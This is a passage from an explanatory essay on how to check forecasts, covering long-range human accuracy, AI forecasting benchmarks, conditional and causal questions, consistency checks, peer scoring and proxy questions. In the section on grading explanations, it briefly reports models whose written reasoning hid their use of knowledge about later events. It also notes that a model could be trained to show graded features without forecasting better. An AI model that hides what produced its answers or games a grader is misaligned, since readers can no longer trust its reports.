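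Accuracy therefore lasted longer on the subject where specialists were already ahead at five years, as we would expect if short-term skill carries over. But this compares only two subjects, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea, of the countries on the nuclear list, conducted tests. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country and deadline as independent, although most of the countries appear six times. The specialists stayed ahead when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that tested, so easy questions about Sweden or Brazil don't explain the result, though luck still might.

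A long record can also mislead about catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06, where lower is better. A single attack before 2007 would have changed the scores to 0.85 and 0.73, reversing the ranking.

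Long deadlines also require arithmetic that short ones don't. If an event has a constant chance f in each period and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If risk stays constant, a 20% chance of an event within five years implies a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than constant risk implies. That isn't always a mistake, because risk can change over time. But a forecaster could be well calibrated at five years and far too low at 25 just from raising the later forecasts too little.

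### Why long records are rare

Tetlock's data are unusual because somebody wrote down precise questions and numerical probabilities, then waited for the outcomes. In a review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for other long-range forecasts to score and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of several ordinary ones. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000. The definition of a city is somewhat ambiguous, and the two sources that Muehlhauser's contractor found gave no figures for 2000 itself.

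Few forecasters in the old exercises stated probabilities, so we can't tell their confident claims from their tentative ones. The exercises usually didn't record what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted, so we can't judge how hard the questions were. Most exercises had no plan to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. Even a well-scored exercise may not show which methods helped, and its questions may not resemble the decisions a funder faces today.

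Muehlhauser did find a hint that skill fades slowly over shorter periods. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were at about chance level roughly 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters were well above chance at that point, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Accuracy here means how well forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. A year is much longer than the period most AI tests cover, but much shorter than 25 years.

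### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have studied the related problem of when to trust a professional's intuition. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for research on skilled firefighters and nurses. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they set out to debate the subject and found that they mostly agreed.

They name two conditions. The environment must contain regular, valid clues to what will happen, and the person must have enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Nursing in newborn intensive care meets both. Nurses see many sick babies, infection has early signs, and a blood test soon shows whether they were right. Some nurses could detect infections before the tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how.

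Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is weak. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century doctor kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he infected them when he examined their tongues with unwashed hands to confirm his hunches.

People who are skilled at one task may not be skilled at a related one, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which makes them confident, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous.

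The nuclear results suggest that Kahneman and Klein were too sweeping when they concluded from Tetlock's earlier research that long-term political forecasting was close to impossible. Building a bomb takes years of partly visible work, so there can be valid clues a decade ahead. By contrast, a border may move because a government suddenly collapses.

Kahneman and Klein's argument was about human intuition, but it applies in part to AI forecasters. Algorithms do well with weak clues because they use them consistently. In a review of 136 studies that they cite, algorithms beat clinicians' judgement in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in eight. But an algorithm needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that stay much the same. Questions that resolve in weeks provide plenty of similar cases with measurable outcomes, while questions about 2040 provide neither.

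A model trained on short-term questions could therefore learn rules that fail on long-term ones. One such rule might be the pattern Bosse and colleagues noticed, that big institutions' plans almost never happen within three months. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, a model that answers close to zero will do very well on one-month questions, but the chance of the event happening within ten years is 70%.

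Statistical corrections carry the same risk. The AIA Forecaster's correction for hedging would turn a 7% forecast for 2040 into about 1%. Nobody has enough resolved long-range forecasts to know whether that would improve accuracy.

### How AI accuracy changes with distance

ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so the longest won't resolve until 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a faster test from Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer players run each game to turn 60. Language models then read a report on the state of the game world and forecast conditions at seven later points, 30 turns apart. The software continues the game and scores the forecasts immediately. Nobody can leak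 the answers, because the games are new.

On yes-or-no questions, nine leading models from 2025 averaged a Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The second score is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. They made almost no errors on questions about the current turn, so they weren't misreading the reports.

More capable models don't necessarily forecast better at long range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The models forecast quantities, such as the money in a treasury, rather than yes-or-no outcomes. For each quantity, a model gave five points on its range of likely values. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy. A positive number means more capable models forecast better.

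| | Shortest forecast | Longest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | +0.67 (30 turns) | −0.42 (210 turns) |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The more capable models were better at spotting fast growth, but they extended it too far. They raised the top of their range to follow the trend, so the top was much too high when the trend broke. To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention ended them. The correlation was −0.62 in those simulations and +0.61 when growth was linear before the same kind of crash. Seasonal flu, which grows less explosively, didn't show the reversal either.

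Yes-or-no scoring hides the problem because it checks a forecast at only one threshold. Suppose an epidemic stands at 1,000 cases a week, and two models both give an 80% chance that it will be above 1,000 in 20 weeks. One gives a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and the other a 10% chance of more than 50,000. Cases then fall to 200. Both models get a Brier score of 0.64, although the second would have led a hospital to prepare for a far larger disaster. A score for the whole range, which in effect adds up Brier scores at every threshold, would penalise the second model much more. On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better (+0.45).

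These results don't mean that strong AI forecasters are generally worse than weak ones at long range. In most of the tests on real data, the models were given unlabeled numbers, had little room to reason and could not search. Adding one sentence that identified the measles figures as cases of a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models tested both ways. The researchers also picked their COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation examples because the trend had broken. The measles data are stronger evidence because they include every season with usable records.

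Knowing the history didn't always help, though. When asked directly, models correctly identified the crises behind the hyperinflation data in 46 of 48 tries, but naming the country and period didn't improve the pattern there. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

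### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of winning an election and, if it wins, there is a 42% chance that a recession follows. The conditional forecast is 42%. A forecaster who misunderstands the question might answer 21%, the chance that both happen.

AI systems were poor at conditional questions until recently and may still be. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as Alexander reported in November 2026 after talking to its researchers. The models didn't seem able to fully handle the concept of a condition. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected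 a better measurement within a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers, although there isn't yet good evidence that AI makes them accurately.

Conditional questions are slow to score because each one counts only if its condition comes true. A perfect forecaster needs about 155 ordinary questions to prove an advantage over a crowd whose forecasts are off by 20 percentage points. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, the forecaster needs about 1,550 conditional questions, of which about 1,395 will be void.

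The difference between two conditional forecasts is even harder to check. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok described the American economy of 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump, 500 times for each model and statistic. All three predicted better results under Harris. Because Trump won, only the forecasts for his presidency can be checked, not the predicted difference between the two. The models may agree only because they learned from similar text.

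### When a correct conditional forecast misstates the cause

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another. Alexander imagines someone in 2025 who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would hurt the economy, and so asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win. A weak economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and might also last into 2027. A bad economy in 2027 would then be more likely if the Democrats won, even if their victory did no harm.

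In 100 hypothetical versions of that election, the economy is already weak in 50. Whoever wins, a weak economy leads to recession half the time and a strong one a tenth of the time.

| | Democrats win | Recessions after | Republicans win | Recessions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak economy in 2026 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong economy in 2026 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

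The correct conditional forecasts are 42% and 18%, and a proper score would reward an AI for giving them. A voter who read them as effects would conclude that electing Democrats adds 24 points to the risk of recession, when in this example it adds nothing. If a Democratic victory lowered the risk by 5 points in both kinds of economy, the forecasts would be 37% and 18%, and the party would still look harmful.

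Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y in the cases where X happens. They write the causal probability as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen and everything before it stays the same. Comparing the table's rows instead of its totals gives the causal answer. The risk is 50% under either party in a weak economy and 10% under either party in a strong one. Weighting the two kinds of economy equally gives 30% for both parties.

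The institute's researchers suggested to Alexander that AI could do this on a large scale, making a separate conditional forecast for each combination of background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast but fairly easy for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

The method depends on choosing the right facts. Leaving out something that affects both the vote and the economy, such as a war, leaves some of the original error in place. Including something the election changes, such as a tax law passed in 2027, can remove part of the effect the user wants to measure. An AI may choose them well, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that it will.

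A user can also ask an AI the causal question directly. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes its separate tool for choices the user controls as answering "a causal question rather than a correlational one". Astral Codex Ten points out that a prediction market can't do this because no resolution rule can express the causal claim, whereas an AI will answer without one. The answer may be useful, but nobody can score it, because we can't observe what would have happened under the other choice.

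Randomised experiments are an important exception because they assign a treatment by chance, so the untreated group shows what would have happened without it. In Vivalt's test, GPT-6 Astra beat simple rules at forecasting the results of economics experiments. These were causal forecasts that could be checked against measured results. AI therefore has some record on the effects of things like school programmes, where researchers can treat some people and not others, but no such record on the effects of elections, treaties or wars.

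### Replaying history in a game

Tetlock and colleagues ended their paper with a related problem, which is that we can't tell from one run of history whether the yearly risk of nuclear war since 1997 was 5% or a billion times smaller. They recommended using simulations, which can be run many times. Freeciv is one such simulation.

To test a causal forecast, Lee and colleagues copy a saved game at turn 60, make one change and let the software play on. In their pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The forecaster reads the same report, is told about the change and forecasts what will happen in the changed game. Because the researchers made the change themselves, nothing that happened before turn 60 can explain both the change and the outcome.

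They also plan to collect many unaltered games and record what happens when a civilisation becomes a republic of its own accord. That would give the ordinary conditional answer. Rich civilisations may be more likely to become republics, for instance, just as a weak economy may help one party. Comparing the two answers would show whether an AI can tell a cause from a correlation.

So far there are only pilot results. All nine models forecast the altered worlds better when told about the change, improving their Brier scores by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding a condition with no real content barely changed its score (0.165 against 0.169), so the word "if" alone didn't make its forecasts worse. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than answering 50% to every question. The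 model may have predicted the effects badly, or the switch may have made the world much harder to predict.

Replaying each version only once can't separate the effect of the change from luck. Suppose a civilisation's treasury passes some threshold in 60 of 100 replays with the extra gold and 45 of 100 without it. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. With 1,000 replays of each version, the standard error falls to about 2. Lee and colleagues propose repeated replays, which would let them compare a forecast with something close to the true probability.

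### Would the results apply outside the game?

Alexander makes the best case that results from Freeciv would carry over to the real world. The real world is harder to forecast than the game, but the test only requires the gaps in accuracy between question types to be similar in both. If an AI loses little accuracy moving from ordinary to causal questions in Freeciv, it may lose little elsewhere. Model rankings also overlap to some extent. Across 30 models, scores on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real dataset questions.

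That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests may simply favour smarter models. Freeciv scores correlated about as strongly with a general index of AI ability (0.48). They also correlated much more strongly with ForecastBench scores for forecasts 30 turns ahead (0.63) than for those 150 turns ahead (0.17). Games may therefore be least informative about long-range forecasts, where people most need a substitute test.

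The gaps between question types could also differ. A Freeciv report lists money, cities, armies and technologies in tables, so an AI doesn't have to work out which facts might affect both the cause and the outcome, which was the hard part of the election example. The game's rules are fixed and its computer players follow set routines, while real governments and voters react to what they expect others to do. A model can also learn one game's rules from practice. *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that training on outcomes in the game *Honor of Kings* raised a model's accuracy at predicting changes in play to 74.2%, a gain of 27% over the untrained model. An AI trained on thousands of Freeciv replays might make excellent causal forecasts about Freeciv but not about anything else.

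If superforecasters clearly beat the public on the Freeciv questions, as they do on real events, the game probably measures some of the same skill. So far only ten members of the public have tried the questions, and their pooled forecasts scored 0.154, no better than the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. For causal questions, researchers could check whether the models that best predict the effect of 500 extra gold in the game also best predict the results of new randomised experiments.

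## Can a forecast be checked without waiting for the outcome?

A forecast can be partly checked before its outcome is known. Researchers have tried four substitutes for the outcome: whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether other forecasters agree, how good the written reasoning looks, and how well the forecaster does on related questions that resolve sooner. Each can catch some bad forecasts, but a forecaster could pass any of them and still be wrong.

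### Probabilities that must fit together

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing AI forecasters for logical consistency in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Nobody knows yet whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, but a model's probabilities for Yes and No must add up to 100%. If a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers must be wrong, though the test doesn't reveal which.

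The table gives the share of tests in which two older models broke a rule badly. For the first rule, "badly" means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
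| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Even very strong systems can fail such tests. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when Fluri and colleagues merely rotated or mirrored the board. These failures were rare, and nobody could have found them by watching the engine win games.

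### A certain profit

Inconsistent probabilities would let a bettor make money whatever happens. Suppose an AI gives event A a 30% chance, event B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 25% chance. The first two forecasts imply a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance of both, not 25%.

If the AI has to trade at its own probabilities, the bettor can sell it a contract for 25 cents that pays $1 if both A and B happen. The bettor then buys half of a $1 contract on A for 15 cents, and a $1 contract on B for 50 cents, which is refunded if A doesn't happen.

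| Profit in cents | A and B happen | A happens without B | A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "A and B" | −75 | +25 | +25 |
| Buy half a contract on A | +35 | +35 | −15 |
| Buy "B if A" | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when one assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes could produce every forecast in the set.

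*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turns this theorem into a measure of inconsistency. A bet of size b on an event earns b(x − p), where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a bet against the event, b is negative. The measure is the largest total profit a bettor can guarantee when the sizes of all the bets add up to $1.

In one example, a model forecast a share's return for a single day. It gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. At those odds, betting on each of the first two and against the third guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents if each winning bet pays a third of a dollar. The same figure measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, because they would add up if the first two were raised and the third lowered by 1.1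 percentage points each.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models from 2024 on ten consistency rules and compared their inconsistency with their Brier scores. A positive correlation between the two means that more consistent models were more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
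|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule from the betting example gave the highest correlation on the platform questions. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and part of the correlation comes from better models doing better in general. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the ten rules together were only slightly more informative than that exam.

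Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link between consistency and accuracy among 15 models forecasting share returns, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Betting against the most consistent model's forecasts could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar, compared with 20 cents for the least consistent, although all 15 models had Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy. The forecasts also became less consistent when Andrews and Sarkar added a news headline, and irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold. This is a concern for AI forecasters that read dozens of web pages before answering.

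These correlations compare whole models, so they give little reason to trust a particular forecast. Making a model more consistent also doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency rules the system targeted, but not reliably on other rules or on accuracy. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, serious inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

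The influence may run mainly from accuracy to consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions made it more consistent, although the training didn't aim for consistency.

Inconsistency between forecasts reveals only the minimum amount of error in them. Suppose an AI gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning, and exactly one of them must win. Its average Brier score will be 0.26 whoever wins, and changing both forecasts to 50% improves it to 0.25. But if one candidate really has a 95% chance, the corrected forecasts are still 45 points off, and a consistency check can't detect that error.

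A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example by being certain of a single absurd scenario. One who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewordings but fails the rule about A and B, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help explain why that rule was more informative.

A major advantage of consistency checks is that they work on questions about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Consistency checks also work on conditional forecasts, whether or not the condition comes true.

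### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to score a forecast against other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. If a forecaster answers f and the other team's median is m, the forecaster's penalty is

(f − m)².

The best strategy is to predict what the other team will answer. If its members are skilled and trying to be right, the best prediction should usually be a forecaster's own honest estimate.

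But honesty is not the only stable strategy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They earn the full prize if they all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling. If one of them is known to work hard whatever the others do, the other two have to work hard to match her, assuming that careful people will reach the same answer.

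The rule also discourages people from using information that only they have. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, but expects the other team to answer 50%, gets the best score by answering 50%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a document, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one member of a team of 50 will find it, but that person must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

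A June 2021 experiment tested the method by randomly assigning 1,284 people to three groups. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

| Group | How people could win $100 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | By lottery | −0.34 |
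| Ordinary scoring | By being closest to the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | By being closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |

Reciprocal scoring produced nearly the same accuracy as ordinary scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values that people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match an expert panel as to match reality. It is weaker evidence about questions the panel may get wrong, because the questions tested concerned the next few weeks and had plenty of public data.

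A second study shows the danger of relying on agreement between forecasters. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But the median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Nobody can score the estimates of lives saved, so they may be just as wrong even though the teams agreed.

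### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report there is some chance that the market ends. The organiser then pays all but a few of them according to how well their forecasts match the last one. If the last forecast is r, a forecaster who answered p gets a score of

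r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals r.

The last forecast stands in for the outcome because the person making it has seen the earlier reports and may know something more. Suppose you think an event is 60% likely, and the next piece of evidence is equally likely to justify 90% or 30%. The later forecast will then be 60% on average, so you do best by reporting the 60% you believe. This holds only if you expect later forecasters to interpret the evidence correctly. If you expect them to be too optimistic, you do best by reporting a forecast that is too optimistic as well.

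Settling an ordinary prediction market at its own final price is riskier. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines what a contract is worth. The review describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. Its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected real results to decide the payouts, so their success doesn't show that a market would work if traders knew it would settle at its own price.

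Scoring forecasts against other forecasts may be most useful for finding talent quickly. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 resolved questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to build track records that long. Comparing new forecasters with a trusted crowd could identify promising ones much sooner, but this would miss anyone who is better than the crowd, at least until the questions resolve.

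### When AI systems agree for the wrong reasons

Peer prediction methods score answers using only other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models, with one small model as the judge. Larger models got higher scores across 85 subjects, and scores were higher in subjects where the models were more accurate. The paper tested answers to questions, not forecasts, but the results suggest that agreement among models contains some information about quality.

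Models are trained on much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. If the errors of any two of five models have a correlation of 0.6, averaging all five forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging forecasts from 1.5 independent models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but this figure overstates how similar the models' mistakes are. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and two models make unrelated mistakes of 10 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. All three models also overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

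*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and mistakes in the answer key would make good models seem to fail together. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

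Forecasts also become more alike as they become more accurate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a finding that more accurate AI forecasts are more similar to those of human crowds. Agreement alone therefore can't show whether two models are right or have made the same mistake.

Rewarding agreement can even penalise the most useful model. Aitchison and colleagues sought the best combination of five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where 50% answers earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. Peer scores would probably have been higher for those two and lower for Grok 4, because of the differences that made it valuable. A panel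 of skilled people would be a safer standard for AI forecasts than a panel of similar models, as long as the people hadn't asked the same models first.

### Grading the explanation

A forecast usually comes with reasons, and an assessor can judge those reasons immediately. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to assess more than 55,000 explanations that people wrote in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o looked for 60 features, such as the use of statistics, attention to deadlines and extreme confidence. A statistical model then combined the features into one grade.

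The researchers compared these grades with forecasters' past accuracy in a test that used one season to predict the next. The figures are average correlations with accuracy.

| | Grade of the explanations | Past accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a forecaster over a season | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A track record is a better guide than a grade to who forecasts well, but a grade is useful when a forecaster has no record. Neither helps much in judging a single forecast.

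Grades were much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade. The average edge over other recent forecasts on the same question rose from −0.13 in the lowest-graded group to −0.04 in the third lowest. It rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 within each of the middle three and top three groups.

Human raters tend to prefer longer explanations. In one sample of 5,190 explanations, their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, which was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's grades, but the comparison was unfair because only GPT-4o saw the probabilities. In a newer study, on questions that resolved in 2025, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than AI grades did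 (0.19 against 0.16), though the AI grades were still better at identifying accurate forecasters.

All of these explanations came from people, and there are good reasons to doubt the method would work as well on AI explanations. A language model can write a careful page with statistics and counterarguments to support almost any number. Most AI explanations would probably earn grades in the range where the method distinguishes least. A developer could train a model to display the 60 features without improving its forecasts. A model's explanation may also leave out what produced the forecast, as happened in backtests where models used knowledge of later events without mentioning it.

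### Questions that resolve sooner

A proxy question resolves soon and stands in for a question that resolves late or never. To create one, a researcher can ask what people would expect to see in the next few years if the distant event were going to happen, then write questions about those signs and give them clear resolution rules.

A good proxy has an uncertain answer that would change the distant forecast a lot. Let q be the chance that the proxy resolves Yes, and let d₁ and d₀ be the chances of the distant event after a Yes and after a No. Learning the proxy's answer improves the expected Brier score of the distant forecast by

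q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₀)².

One example is the forecast that respiratory infections in the United States have a 7% chance of halving by 2040. The figures below are invented to show how proxies can differ.

| Proxy question | Chance of Yes | Distant forecast after Yes | Distant forecast after No | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a nasal spray halve infections in a large trial by 2029? | 10% | 40% | 3.3% | 0.012 |
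| Will a vaccine against all colds go on sale next year? | 0.1% | 90% | 6.9% | 0.0007 |
| Will Congress hold a hearing on colds next year? | 50% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 0.00003 |

The vaccine would be the most dramatic news, but it is so unlikely that there is little to learn from asking about it. The hearing is uncertain but almost irrelevant.

The method's weakness is that the proxy's outcome tests q but not d₁ or d₀. Two forecasters could both give the trial a 10% chance of success but disagree about whether success would raise the chance of the distant outcome to 40% or to 10%. The trial's result can't show which of them is right. The proxy may also stop predicting the distant outcome if people start aiming at the proxy itself, for example if a company designs its trial around the easiest infections to prevent.

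Proxies work better for deciding between two views of the world that make different predictions about the near future. Suppose optimists give each of ten independent trials a 40% chance of success, and pessimists give each a 10% chance. Each success favours the optimists by 4 to 1, and each failure favours the pessimists by 3 to 2. Four successes in ten would favour the optimists by about 22 to 1, and one success would favour the pessimists by about 10 to 1.

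Choosing proxies takes judgement that is hard to score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes good proxies as elusive for existential risks, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. It proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' opinions, including opinions about which questions are most informative. This gives forecasters a reason to choose proxies carefully, but a whole panel could still agree on a poor one. Whoever runs the test should at least fix the list of proxies in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones that turn out badly.

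### Exposing, ranking and supporting

The four methods differ in what they can establish about a forecaster.

| Method | Exposes a bad forecaster | Ranks forecasters | Supports a particular probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Yes, by proving that at least one answer is wrong | Roughly, among models of different ability | No |
| Agreement with other forecasters | Often, if the others are good | Yes, up to the others' own level | Only as far as the others are accurate and independent |
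| Grades for explanations | Yes, among people | Less well than past accuracy | Barely |
| Proxy questions | Yes, once enough of them resolve | Yes, on the proxies themselves | Only if the link to the distant question is right |

The easiest way to check the AI's 7% forecast that cold infections will halve by 2040 is to ask it for the chance that they will halve by 2035. If it answers 9%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, because halving by 2035 also counts as halving by 2040. An answer of 4% would be consistent with the 7% forecast but wouldn't show that 7% is right, since someone who believed the true figure was 25% could be just as consistent. Evidence for 7% in particular would have to come from the AI's record on similar health questions that have already resolved, and from proxies for which people who believe 7% expect different results from those who believe 25%.

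## Can forecasts about AI progress and AI risk be checked?

If someone predicts that an AI model will reach a given test score by December, anyone can check the prediction in January. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. If AI causes human extinction by 2100, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, the answer will come too late for today's decisions. So far, accuracy on AI progress hasn't shown whom to believe about AI risk. The progress forecasts are still worth studying because most of them missed in the same direction.

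### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Four were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

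| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise of typical size, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

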